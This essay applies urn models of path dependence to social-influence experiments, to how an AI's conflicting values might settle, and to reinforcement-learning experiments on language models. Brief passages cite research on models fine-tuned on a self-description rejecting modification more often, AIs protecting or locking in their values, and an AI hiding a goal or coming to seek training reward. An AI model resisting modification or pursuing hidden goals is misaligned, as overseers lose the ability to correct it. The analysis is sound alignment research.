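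Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, explained the disagreement by estimating the urn function for each choice in these experiments, which they call the influence curve. An option can lose its lead despite strong influence if that influence builds up gradually as the option becomes more popular. On one standard S-shaped curve, people choose A 40 per cent of the time when the options are equally popular and 83 per cent of the time when A has 90 per cent of earlier choices. Because 83 per cent is less than A's existing share, that share falls, eventually to about 7 per cent. With a somewhat steeper curve, 94 per cent of newcomers choose A when it has 90 per cent of earlier choices, and A can then hold about 96 per cent of the market.

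The measured curves often had a different shape, fairly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, because many people respond mainly to which option is ahead and less to how far ahead it is. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the size of this jump the marginal majority effect, *M*, and compare it with *d*, the gap between the two options' chances when neither is ahead. Suppose people in that case choose A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, so *d* is 20 points. Once A has just over half of the choices, the chance that the next person picks it is 40 per cent plus half of *M*. If *M* is 10 points, that chance is 45 per cent, and A loses its lead. If *M* is 30 points, it is 55 per cent, and A can keep a narrow majority indefinitely.

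They proved that a lasting majority for the less appealing option is always possible if the jump (*M*) is greater than the difference in appeal (*d*). Such a majority appeared in at least one world for 27 of the 28 choices that met this condition, and for only 5 of the 29 that did not. In van de Rijt's experiment, the jump was between 7 and 23 points for five of the seven choices, but where it was large, the difference in appeal was even larger. His participants followed majorities, but not strongly enough to outweigh their own preferences.

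The score of 27 out of 28 probably overstates the theory's success. Frey and van de Rijt ran at least ten worlds of 100 people for each question. If 45 per cent of people choose A with no social influence, a world of 100 ends with a majority for A about 13 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten such worlds does so about three-quarters of the time. Chance can therefore make pairs of nearly equal appeal look locked in, and these are also the pairs for which *M* most easily exceeds *d*. Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that longer trials might have corrected some of these majorities. Chance is a less likely explanation for the political experiment, where the jumps were as large as 70 points.

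Positive feedback was at work in all these experiments, but whether it could keep the wrong option ahead depended on the shape of the response. That shape seems to depend on how much people know and what they see. The jump was largest for geometry questions, which require expertise, and smaller for visual puzzles, which anyone can attempt. Participants who learn only which side is ahead get the same information whether its share is 51 or 95 per cent, so they cannot tell when its lead is shrinking. The same crowd might correct itself if it saw the actual counts.

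Even when the better-liked option wins every rerun, its margin of victory may be unpredictable. For example, if A's share had attractors at 0.1 and 0.4, B would always win, but its share could settle at either 0.9 or 0.6.

### When people never see the alternative

Van de Rijt's appendix describes another version of his experiment, in which popularity also controlled what people could choose. For each newcomer, the computer picked two earlier participants at random. If those two had chosen differently, the newcomer chose between the options. If they had chosen the same option, the computer recorded it as the newcomer's choice. The false lead was again 93 per cent.

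If A's share is *x* and a fraction *c* of the people who face a real choice take A, the chance that the next recorded choice is A is *x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*c*. Subtracting *x* leaves

*x*(1 − *x*)(2*c* − 1),

which is positive whenever *c* is above one half. With free choice, A needs 93 per cent of newcomers to sustain a 93 per cent lead. Here it needs only a bare majority of the few who get to choose. In two of the seven pairs, 54 and 55 per cent of them chose A, and these were the two in which van de Rijt found lock-in.

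The rule also makes corrections very slow. In one of the other pairs, 42 per cent chose A, so its lead should eventually disappear. But if that percentage stayed constant, the number of participants would have to grow more than ten-millionfold before A's share fell from 93 per cent to one half. Van de Rijt concludes that undeserved success lasts mostly because barriers keep people from trying the alternatives, and much less because people want to follow the crowd. The political experiment suggests that he underestimates the crowd's influence in at least some settings.

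In all these experiments, the researchers treated quality as fixed and measured it among people who saw nobody else's choices. Over a longer period, influence may change what people like. Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025), in *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, used Spotify data to estimate how listeners influence one another, then simulated the collective effects. They found that a form of influence that widens the range of things a person does can break the link between people's initial preferences and the outcome they produce together. The simulated histories are only as reliable as the estimated rules behind them. But if influence does widen tastes this way, initial preferences will predict the outcome less well the longer the process runs.

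## Whether the resolution of an AI's conflicting values could work this way

In the experiments with songs and pictures, people influenced one another's choices. A single AI system might similarly influence itself, if how it resolves one conflict between its values affects how it resolves the next. The argument that this could lead to settled but unpredictable values has five premises.

1. The system starts with preferences that conflict or leave some questions open.
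2. It resolves the conflicts one at a time, in an order that depends on circumstance.
3. Each resolution makes similar resolutions more likely.
4. Later resolutions count for less, or the system protects earlier ones from change.
5. The chance element in the order does not average out.

The conclusion is that the system's values almost surely settle, at an end point that nothing known at the start determines.

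This form of the argument, the urn model and the calculations that follow are reconstructions, but parts of the argument come from the literature. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes how an AI system might replace its conflicting values with simpler ones. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, considers how unpredictable people's wishes might become as they learn and reflect. Forethought discusses agents that choose their own future preferences. None of these uses an urn model to show that values would settle.

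### Balls, colours and draws

Suppose an AI assistant sometimes has to choose between honesty and kindness, and treats each of its rulings as a precedent.

| In the urn | In the assistant |
|---|---|
| Colour | The value that prevails, honesty or kindness |
| Ball | A precedent for one of the two values |
| Starting balls | The inclinations that training leaves, measured in precedents |
| Draw | A new conflict, in which the assistant recalls one precedent at random and follows it |
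| Reinforcement | The new ruling joins the precedents |
| Share of red | The fraction of precedents that favour honesty |

The precedents could be entries in a memory file or changes that further training makes to the assistant's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine its behaviour.

Two people write to the assistant. A job applicant asks whether his covering letter is dull, and it is. A widow asks whether her husband would have lived if she had called the ambulance sooner, and he probably would have. The applicant's case leans slightly towards honesty, because he can still rewrite the letter, and the widow's leans slightly towards kindness. As in Pemantle's version of the urn, we can give each case a number between 0 and 1, and honesty prevails if its current share of the precedents is at least that number. Let the applicant's number be 0.4 and the widow's 0.6.

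If the assistant starts with one precedent on each side, the order in which the applicant and the widow write decides both cases. When the applicant writes first, the assistant tells him the truth, honesty's share of the precedents rises to 2/3, and the assistant then tells the widow the truth as well. When the widow writes first, the assistant comforts her, honesty's share falls to 1/3, and the assistant then tells the applicant that his letter is fine.

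If heavy training gives the assistant a hundred precedents on each side, the first ruling moves honesty's share only from 0.5 to about 0.502 or 0.498. The applicant therefore gets the truth and the widow gets comfort, whichever case comes first. Early rulings can change the result only in cases that were already very close.

The long-run results differ just as much. From the 1+1 start, honesty's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a one-in-five chance that one value ends up winning at least 90 per cent of conflicts. From the 100+100 start, honesty's share ends between 0.43 and 0.57 in 95 per cent of runs. Training could also favour one side. If it supplied 160 precedents for honesty and 40 for kindness, the 95 per cent range for honesty's share would be roughly 0.74 to 0.85. A developer could forecast honesty's final share fairly closely in the last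 two cases, but not in the first.

The size of each step also matters, as it does in the urn. Heavy training gives no extra protection if the developer turns every new ruling into a hundred equally weighted training examples.

An assistant might also keep separate precedents for different subjects, such as medical news and amateur poetry. With twenty subjects and an even start in each, there are about a million possible combinations of long-run majorities, all equally likely at the outset. An observer who saw the first ruling on each subject could predict that the value it favoured would hold the long-run majority. From 1+1 starts, she would average fifteen correct predictions but get all twenty right only 0.3 per cent of the time.

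### Why unresolved values make the order matter

The philosopher Christian List, in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies agents that consider propositions one at a time and let earlier decisions constrain later ones. Suppose an assistant is inclined to accept all three of these statements:

- It should never mislead a user.
- It should never cause a grieving user avoidable pain.
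- Sometimes it can avoid causing a grieving user pain only by misleading her.

The three are inconsistent as a set, although any two of them are consistent. The assistant therefore accepts the first two it considers and has to reject the last, so it can end up in three different positions depending on the order.

List proves that this strong kind of path dependence occurs if and only if the agent's initial dispositions violate what he calls strong consistency, which roughly requires that they can all hold together. A weaker kind occurs if the dispositions are consistent but omit some of their implications. For example, an assistant might believe that misleading users is wrong and that white lies mislead them, but have no view about whether white lies are wrong. It records no view if it considers white lies first, but if it considers them last, its earlier decisions commit it to condemning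 them.

The argument therefore needs the first premise, at least for agents of this kind. If an assistant's values are consistent and already include everything they imply, the order makes no difference. *Framing as Path-Dependence* (Gold and List 2002) uses the same idea to explain framing effects, in which a person's choice depends on how someone presents the question. An assistant with implicitly inconsistent values might decide differently depending on which consideration a user mentions first.

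Yudkowsky uses *muddle* to mean self-contradiction, as in a man who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. He uses *spread* to mean unpredictability, as in a man who has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. In these terms, the argument is that resolving muddle one piece at a time can create spread.

The terms come from Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky thinks Freds with different histories would probably write different AIs. This is a thought experiment about rerunning history, so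 it shows what he expects but isn't independent evidence for it.

Ngo acknowledges that it is controversial whether current AI systems have values. But assistants already have to decide which instructions to follow and how, and he suggests modelling this as a balance between values such as obedience, brevity and kindness. He defines value systematization as learning to represent existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. New situations might trigger it, which would make its timing depend on circumstances.

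Ngo's examples also suggest how the order of mergers could matter. Obedience and human morality might merge into a concern for what people would have wanted in some idealised setting, while obedience and appearing trustworthy might merge into a desire for high reward in training. If obedience has already become part of a concern for what people would want, it may be less likely to become part of a desire for reward, though Ngo does not say that the order decides between these mergers.

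A system could collect a thousand conflicts and look for the set of rules that best fits them all, instead of resolving each as it comes up, so their order would not matter. It could also decline to decide. Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave a problem pending and call a programmer when there is too much spread and muddle. Even then, someone has to choose the order of the larger stages. In *CEV*, an online discussion of his proposal, one participant recommends making humanity's wishes coherent before extrapolating them, arguing that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates.

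### When precedents reinforce themselves

Ngo describes systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. Simplicity can be self-reinforcing. If an AI brings all but one of its values under a single principle, the remaining value accounts for a disproportionate part of the complexity, so further simplification may remove it. In the terms of Arthur's model, simplicity provides increasing returns, because a principle becomes more attractive as it covers more values, and conservatism acts like the adopters' natural preferences.

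This kind of feedback could produce a monopoly instead of a stable mixture. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian and judges everything by its effect on welfare. Honesty is now only a means to an end, and they start lying whenever it is useful.

One reader's comment on the essay describes a process closer to the urn. A person whose rules conflict could add a special case stating which rule wins in that situation, and as such cases accumulated, they would gradually change the rules themselves. Another reader doubts that an agent would simplify its values at all. If it cares about three things, finding a simpler fourth that explains them would give it no reason to stop caring about the three. At most, it would use the fourth as a shortcut and keep checking the results against the others. Ngo replies that the original values are often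 underdefined, so it is unclear what they imply when they conflict. His reply is convincing for incomplete values, but less so for a system that already has a definite way of trading its values off against each other.

As in the urns, the outcome is unpredictable only if each resolution makes similar ones so much more likely that the process can settle at more than one end point. One early result suggests the feedback may not be that strong. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), letting coding agents revise their own values reduced the performance differences between values about threefold on one benchmark.

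### The case for convergence through shared reasons

The widow's question differs from the applicant's in ways that a thoughtful assistant would notice without counting precedents. Its answers might therefore not depend on which question came first, and other systems that reasoned well might agree with them.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that very different values could persist for millions of years, but allow that institutions which pursue philosophy ambitiously might all converge on similar behaviour. This could happen if some form of moral realism is true, meaning that some moral facts do not depend on anyone's opinion. They also think most people might reach fairly similar views about what is good if they reflected for long enough.

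Yudkowsky thinks there is probably no single grand theory of value to discover. But if some moral argument would persuade every open-minded person, he expects the extrapolation to include it. Reflection could also reduce spread without such a theory. He imagines someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. In other cases, uncertainty about what kind of person to become could increase spread by affecting millions of later decisions.

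Reasons can be decisive even if the system rarely responds to them. Suppose the assistant usually recalls three precedents at random and follows the majority, as in Franchini's voting rule. In a fraction *r* of conflicts, it ignores the precedents and responds to the reasons in the case, which favour honesty nine times in ten. If honesty's current share is *x*, its chance of winning the next conflict is

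π(*x*) = (1 − *r*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³) + 0.9*r*.

When *r* is 0.1, the assistant ends up choosing honesty in either about 99 per cent of conflicts or about 13 per cent. When *r* rises above about 0.126, the lower end point disappears, and the assistant ends up choosing honesty in nearly all conflicts, whatever the early rulings were. An assistant that responds directly to reasons in just one conflict out of seven, and follows precedent in the other six, can therefore have a predictable end point. But that end point, about 99 per cent, is more extreme than the reasons justify, since they favour honesty in 90 per cent of conflicts.

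This calculation assumes that the precedents do not affect how the assistant interprets the reasons. That may be false. An assistant that has usually favored kindness over honesty may come to see a blunt answer as cruel, and then find strong reasons for kindness where another assistant would find strong reasons for honesty. Two systems could read the same arguments in different orders, judge each in light of those they had already accepted, and still disagree after reading them all.

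A better method of reflection would help only if the system could recognise it as better. The system may be as conflicted about how to weigh intuitions against principles as it is about honesty and kindness. Asking it afterwards whether it approves of the method it used is a weak test, because a system that has come to prize kindness will tend to approve of whatever led it to do so.

Shared reasons could still rule out many end points without selecting one. Fred does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but Yudkowsky is confident that Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that fills the solar system with paperclips. Reflective systems might likewise agree that tormenting users is wrong but still disagree about white lies. An observer could then predict their views on tormenting users but not on white lies.

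### What training contributes

If training ends before the assistant starts making rulings, it supplies only the urn's starting balls. However many there are, nothing brings the assistant back after a long run of unusual rulings. But if the developer keeps training the assistant towards the same target, or the assistant consults the same written principles in every conflict, there is a continuing pull. The end point is then predictable if the principles clearly favour one balance, although a weak pull may take too long to matter.

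Some evidence suggests that training has a strong influence. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most self-modification runs of each of six models, starting with the first prompt the model wrote. But two systems can both list honesty as a value and still disagree about how often it should prevail over kindness. So training might fix which values a system has, while later rulings determine how it ranks them.

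Continued training can also make values narrower. Ngo calls this *value concretization* and gives the example of an AI that wants to acquire resources. If money is the only resource in its later training environments, a desire for money will earn just as much reward as a desire for resources in general, and the broader desire may disappear. He suggests that this could counteract harmful systematization. An AI that behaves well only as a means to some hidden goal might lose that goal if it rarely affects the AI's behavior.

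The outcome can also depend on the starting point through the developers' choices. Yudkowsky notes that programmers would have to define "volition" well enough for the AI to work out an improved definition. Different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", or all to essentially the same result. If they led to different ones, the outcome would depend on the programmers' choice, but someone who knew the definition and could calculate its consequences might still be able to predict it.

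### How values could stop changing

Each new ruling in the urn counts for less because the number of precedents keeps growing. An AI system's values could become harder to change for other reasons. Ngo points out that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, changes a network in small steps, and that early layers can be harder to change than later ones. Developers might also lower the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps, because frequent shifts in a system's core would make it unreliable. He expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, since their larger capacity gives them less need to simplify.

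Small steps won't make values settle on a mixture unless the steps keep shrinking. But if they shrink very quickly, the process can stop almost anywhere. Suppose honesty starts with a share of one half. The first ruling accounts for a tenth of the updated total, the next for a twentieth, the next for a fortieth, and so on. Even if every ruling goes the same way, the share can't rise above about 0.59 or fall below about 0.41. A developer who correctly calculated that the feedback rule's only attractor was 0.9 would still forecast the outcome badly, because the share can't get that far.

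A system might also lock in its values deliberately. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to choose precisely what they believe and prefer, and that this will be easiest for digital people, whose minds run as software that they or others could edit. A religious zealot might make himself unshakeably certain of his faith, or a political extremist might make his loyalty to a party irrevocable. Social pressure could lead more ordinary people to lock in the views their communities demand. Someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would also have little reason to undo the change later.

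Such choices make it more plausible that values would settle, but they do less to show that the result would be unpredictable. Anyone who knew the zealot could have predicted which religion he would choose. Forethought argues that people's final preferences could depend strongly on either their initial preferences or their first choices about how to modify themselves. An observer who knows the initial preferences may be able to predict the outcome if it depends on them. If it depends on the first choices instead, it is unpredictable only when small events affect those choices, such as a chance meeting that leads someone to pick a particular teacher.

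It is uncertain whether AI systems would protect their values in this way. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, a 2026 study, found that some models fine-tuned on a self-description rejected modification more often than their base models, though only in hypothetical choices. Preserving a statement of a value also may not preserve the value itself. Finnveden and colleagues note that digital error correction could keep a record intact for millions of years, but that human values seem to consist of many scattered heuristics and intuitions. If the same is true of an AI, new experiences could change how it applies a perfectly preserved rule.

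### Values that arrive late or run in a circle

So far the assistant has had only two values to choose between, but learning more about the world can create new ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, would eventually die out. The hunter-gatherer could not have formed the computer scientist's desire.

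In a Pólya urn, the first values to appear have a large and lasting advantage simply because they came first. If privacy starts alongside honesty and kindness with one precedent each, its expected final share is one third, but if it first appears with one precedent when the assistant already has 99 others, that share is 1 per cent. A dramatic case could give a late value more weight.

The shares of existing values can settle even while new values keep appearing. Suppose the urn starts with one ball for honesty, one for kindness and one black ball. Whenever the black ball is drawn, the experimenter returns it with a ball of a new colour. The black ball's share of the urn shrinks as other balls accumulate, so new colours become rarer. On average, about six have appeared after a thousand draws and about thirteen after a million. If a colour has *k* of the *N* balls, its expected share after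 the next draw is still *k*/*N*, so each share converges for the same reason as in an ordinary Pólya urn. But nobody could list the possible end points at the start, because they involve values that do not exist yet.

Circular preferences could more directly prevent the assistant's values from settling. Suppose its precedents favour honesty over kindness, kindness over loyalty, and loyalty over honesty. If each victory adds to the winner's weight, the three values' shares of the total weight can rise and fall in turn for ever, as in rock, paper, scissors. The assistant could get a consistent ranking by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal would give a different ranking. It may choose according to which preference first causes trouble, so the result could depend on another accident of timing.

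### Whether the chance averages out

Making the assistant deterministic would not make its values predictable, because nobody would know in advance whether the applicant or the widow would write first. Determinism matters less than how many rulings the assistant makes before any of them can influence the next.

Suppose an AI starts with one precedent for honesty and one for kindness, but adds its rulings to its precedents in batches of a thousand. The first thousand rulings all depend on the same two precedents, so they divide almost evenly between the two values. In the long run, honesty's share has a standard deviation of about 0.02 across runs, compared with 0.289 when each ruling is added immediately. Updating in batches of a thousand has about the same effect as starting with a weight of 600.

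This works only if the rulings within a batch are independent. If a news story or a change in the assistant's instructions pushes the first thousand rulings in the same direction, the batch acts like a single ruling with a weight of one thousand, and chance has more influence than before.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways for an institution run by AI to prevent its values from drifting. It could refer difficult decisions to a fresh copy of the AI with the original values. It could also inform several copies in different ways and let them discuss the question, so that the result depends less on how any one copy learned the relevant background. To remove random drift, it could have many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge independently and follow the majority.

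Fresh copies break the feedback loop, because earlier rulings never influence the copy that makes the decision. Voting has a different effect if the copies all draw on the same growing set of precedents. If 101 copies each recall one precedent at random and vote accordingly, honesty wins about 98 per cent of the time when it has 60 per cent of the precedents. If it starts with 160 precedents to 40, it wins practically every vote. Voting then protects the majority from chance, but it also raises the majority's share from 80 towards 100 per cent, leaving the minority with almost nothing. If each side starts with one precedent, the first vote is a toss-up, and whichever side wins it also wins practically every later vote.

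An AI could instead act only on the values that different histories would all lead to. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, proposes an AI that follows people's extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things. If what people would want depended on which argument they heard first, the AI would have no agreed wish to follow on that question. This would keep accidents of history from guiding the AI, but it would leave some questions unanswered.

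The argument therefore applies best to a single agent that keeps its own memory, acts on each precedent as soon as it sets it, and starts with little training on the conflict. It applies less well to a model whose developer periodically retrains it on many independent conversations. A model could be in both situations at once if each running copy also kept a private memory. The copies would start with the same values but might settle on different ones, even while the average across them barely changed.

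## What experiments on language models show

A language model can reinforce its own choices if a developer trains it on text it has produced, or if it keeps rewriting its own instructions. Only the first changes the model's weights. Researchers have tried both, sometimes repeating a run from the same start with new random draws, so we can ask whether these processes settle and whether reruns end in the same place.

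### Rewarding the answers a model already gives

Developers often train language models on mathematics by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model samples several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the correct solutions more likely. The reward does not depend on how the model reached the answer.

Suppose a model samples eight solutions. Four reach the correct answer by algebra, two by geometry, and two are wrong. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward (1 or 0) and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. In total, algebra gets twice as much reinforcement as geometry, only because it came up twice as often.

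Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a feedback loop explains why training models to give correct answers often makes them more accurate but less varied. The training objective counts only the total probability of a correct answer. A model that always uses algebra can therefore score as well as one that uses algebra and geometry equally, and chance in sampling can decide which method the model comes to favour. Even if three methods start equally likely, nine correct samples will split evenly among them only about 9 per cent of the time. When the split is uneven, the next update favours whichever method came up most.

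To observe the process exactly, one experiment used a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. Each run trained the model for 300 steps, and there were five runs from each of three starting points.

| Starting ratio of the three correct outputs | Favourite's share of the correct probability | Output that came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 57% | The favourite, in all five runs |
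| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 41% | The favourite, in all five runs |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | No favourite | One output in three runs, each of the others in one |

In every run, one of the three correct outputs came to dominate. When they started level, nobody could have predicted which one would win, but when one had a modest early lead, it was a good prediction. Five runs are too few to rule out the early leader losing, though.

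### How far the likeness to a Pólya urn goes

Lochab and colleagues compare this process to a Pólya urn, and the sampling does work the same way, because a method's chance of being sampled, and so reinforced, is its current probability. But a Pólya urn does not produce a monopoly. If it starts with one ball of each of three colours, one colour ends up with more than 90 per cent of the balls in only about 3 per cent of runs.

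Unlike the urn, a training algorithm with a fixed learning rate doesn't give new samples less weight just because it has already seen many others. As with the constant steps discussed earlier, this alone can drive a share to 0 or 1.

However, constant steps can't easily explain why the favourites won all ten runs. In a fair process, each output would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so the favourites would win about 57 per cent of runs from the first start and 41 per cent from the second. They would win all ten only about once in 1,500 attempts. The toy model must therefore also give the leader an advantage.

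A theorem in the paper describes this advantage. If two correct solutions have probabilities π₁ and π₂, with π₁ the larger, the expected change in the logarithm of π₁/π₂ is proportional to π₁ − π₂. The leader's relative advantage therefore tends to grow. Suppose these are the only two correct solutions, wrong answers are rare, and the leader has a share *x* of the correct probability. For small steps, the average push on its share is then proportional to

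*x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1).

The majority-of-three rule produces the same push when every newcomer follows the majority, so the attractors are 0 and 1. An observer who knows the starting probabilities can therefore often predict the winner if the lead is large compared with the randomness in the samples.

The steps in GRPO are not quite constant either. If a fraction *R* of the sampled answers is correct, each correct answer scores √((1 − *R*)/*R*). This is 1 when half are correct, 0.38 when seven out of eight are, and zero when all are. With groups of eight, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time will get every answer correct in about 92 per cent of groups, and it learns nothing from these. Training can therefore stop with more than one method still in use. After 300 steps from the 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 start, the toy model retained about a third of the maximum variety, as measured by entropy,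 which corresponds to one output having roughly nine-tenths of the probability on correct outputs.

Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once a method becomes too rare to appear in the samples. This is true for many practical purposes, but the method's probability never reaches zero in their toy model. In groups of eight samples, a method with a probability of one in a thousand still appears in about one group out of 125. Whether it could recover depends on how long training lasts and how much the dominant method is reinforced between those appearances.

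### Accuracy can settle before variety does

The proposed remedy, UCPO, adds a penalty for favouring some correct solutions over others. This makes an even split among all correct solutions the best possible result, and the toy model stayed close to that split. Like the weak pull in the urn, the penalty gives the model a known target that doesn't depend on early luck.

They also tested UCPO on three real models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Compared with GRPO, it raised the average chance of finding at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. The chance of being right on a single attempt barely changed for the two larger models but fell from 41.8 to 39.7 per cent for the smallest. These results support the claim that ordinary training suppresses some useful solutions, but they don't show whether another training run would suppress the same ones,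 because two runs can have equal success rates while relying on different methods.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its single-attempt success rate on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Someone tracking only single-attempt accuracy would have thought the model had settled, but the range of problems it could solve was still shrinking.

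Chen and colleagues attribute this to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. During training, the proportion of training problems on which at least seven of eight samples were correct rose from 16 to 64 per cent. Further reinforcement on such problems does little for accuracy but continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours. When they instead updated the model only on problems for which all eight samples had failed, its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. The loss of variety therefore depends on which problems the model is trained on, and reinforcement learning need not cause it.

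### A bias that spreads across many problems

An assistant that keeps separate precedents for 20 subjects could end up with any of about a million combinations of majorities. But subjects in a neural network share parameters, so training on one can change the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows how this can reduce a huge number of possible outcomes to two.

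Ding studies training without an answer key. The model samples several answers to each problem, and the algorithm rewards those that agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. This often helps at first, but later the answers can become more uniform and less accurate. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. According to Ding, earlier experiments found that such training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

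To explain this, Ding uses a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. Each problem has its own parameter, and a shared parameter moves all the problems towards the same answer. The shared parameter might represent a general preference for a certain format or value. If the model answers plus on a problem with probability *p* and draws three samples, the average push towards plus is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). This is the majority-of-three formula again, but here it describes a push on the log-odds of plus instead of on a share.

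Without a shared parameter, each problem would tend towards whichever answer started out more probable, so an observer who knew the starting probabilities could forecast most of the outcomes. The shared parameter changes this because the push towards the more probable answer is strongest when that answer has a probability of about 79 per cent. Suppose the probability of plus starts at 60 per cent on half the problems and 40 per cent on the other half, and a small shared bias raises these figures to 62.4 and 42.4. The push is now 0.058 towards plus on the first half but only 0.037 towards minus on the second, so the shared parameter's bias towards plus grows.

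If the problems had started at 90 and 10 per cent, the same bias would have raised them to 90.9 and 10.9. The pushes would then have been 0.068 towards plus and 0.076 towards minus, so the bias would have shrunk. In this model, a shared bias shrinks when the starting percentages are near 0 or 100 and grows when they are near 50.

The number of problems matters because each problem's own parameter is updated only when that problem comes up, whereas the shared parameter is updated on every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the growth of confidence on each one but not that of the shared bias, so the bias has longer to grow before confidence on the individual problems is high enough to counteract it. The next table applies Ding's formula to the default settings, in which one answer to each problem starts with a probability of 62 per cent.

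| Number of problems | Growth of a small shared bias before the problems resist it |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1.9 times |
| 256 | 3.7 times |
| 512 | 14 times |
| 1,024 | 190 times |

Doubling the number of problems squares the growth factor, which makes the threshold sharp. In simulations with these settings, half the runs collapsed when there were about 536 problems. Well below that number, the model roughly kept its separate leaning on each problem, and accuracy stayed near its initial 80 per cent. Well above it, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose to nearly its maximum.

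Whether reruns agree therefore depends on the number of problems. Close to the threshold, with 584 problems, runs with identical settings ended differently, and some collapsed only partially. The random draws in roughly the first 100 of 300 passes decided the result, which then hardly changed. Far above the threshold, one can predict that the model will give the same answer to everything, but not which answer, because Ding's simulations start with the two answers exactly balanced.

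Ding also simulated models that started above the 79 per cent level of confidence. Across 18 combinations of settings, with 16 runs of each, no answer changed, even with up to 16,384 problems. Most of these combinations also had ten times the usual training. When the model started out confident on 70 per cent of the problems and uncertain on the rest, it could still collapse, though this took about 14,700 problems.

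### The same collapse in a small neural network

The guarantee for confident models did not hold for a real network. Ding trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network trained first with correct labels, then with majority-vote rewards alone. One version had reached 89 per cent accuracy and was so confident that the theory predicted essentially no growth in a shared bias, but it still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

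The network experiments provide good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse. Ding built another version in which swapping the two groups of digits always reversed the network's preference, so no parameter could push every answer the same way. This version never collapsed in 168 runs, but with a strong shared bias added, it collapsed in 335 of 336.

Forecasting individual cases was harder. Ding used measurements of each network, taken before majority-vote training, to predict whether most runs under given settings would collapse. The predictions were right for 71 per cent of the settings, but always predicting collapse would have been right for 73 per cent. The measurements were more useful for ranking networks by risk. Prediction was difficult partly because some networks changed during training in ways that made the initial measurements out of date.

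Ding tried to prevent collapse by rewarding the network for keeping its answers balanced between plus and minus. With a strong enough reward, none of 24 runs ended with the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks had become confident in some other rule, which matched no simple feature of the digits more than 58 per cent of the time. Ding suggests that once the reward had blocked the most obvious shared bias, another one took over. A developer who blocks one bad end point can't assume that training will lead to the intended one.

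All 924 main runs of this network took about 40 minutes on an ordinary computer processor, and Ding tested no pretrained language model. In an assistant, the shared parameter might be a general tendency towards candour that affects how it handles medical news, amateur poetry and many other subjects. The experiments make it plausible that such subjects would settle together, but they do not measure how strongly the subjects are linked in a large model.

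### Training a model on its own text

A developer can also have a model generate a large body of text, train the model on all of it without any reward, and repeat the process. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, did this with five small models, starting from their released versions and running ten rounds with 3,000 passages of text in each.

In text generated by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, words such as "however" and "moreover" became more than twice as common. Question marks fell by 92 per cent and passive constructions by 56 per cent. The model also became better at predicting its own text. Its perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable, fell from 41 to 13. The last three values were 14.8, 13.7 and 13.1, so the decline was slowing but had not clearly stopped.

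Some of these changes were similar across models, while others went in opposite directions. Words like "however" also became about twice as common in Pythia-1.4B, but its question marks increased by 44 per cent and its parentheses by 723 per cent, compared with a 57 per cent fall in parentheses in GPT-2. Liu found that features requiring more complex sentence structure generally declined more, but this explained only about 29 per cent of the variation in how features ranked. Comparing different models also cannot separate lasting differences between them from chance. Finding out whether a model's question marks always disappear would require repeating the process with that same model.

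Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations, with five runs at each setting. With ordinary sampling, samples of 13,000 words from the last generation contained 24 per cent fewer distinct words than samples from the original model. Yet the most common word made up a smaller share of the text, and the chance that two words picked at random would match fell by nearly half.

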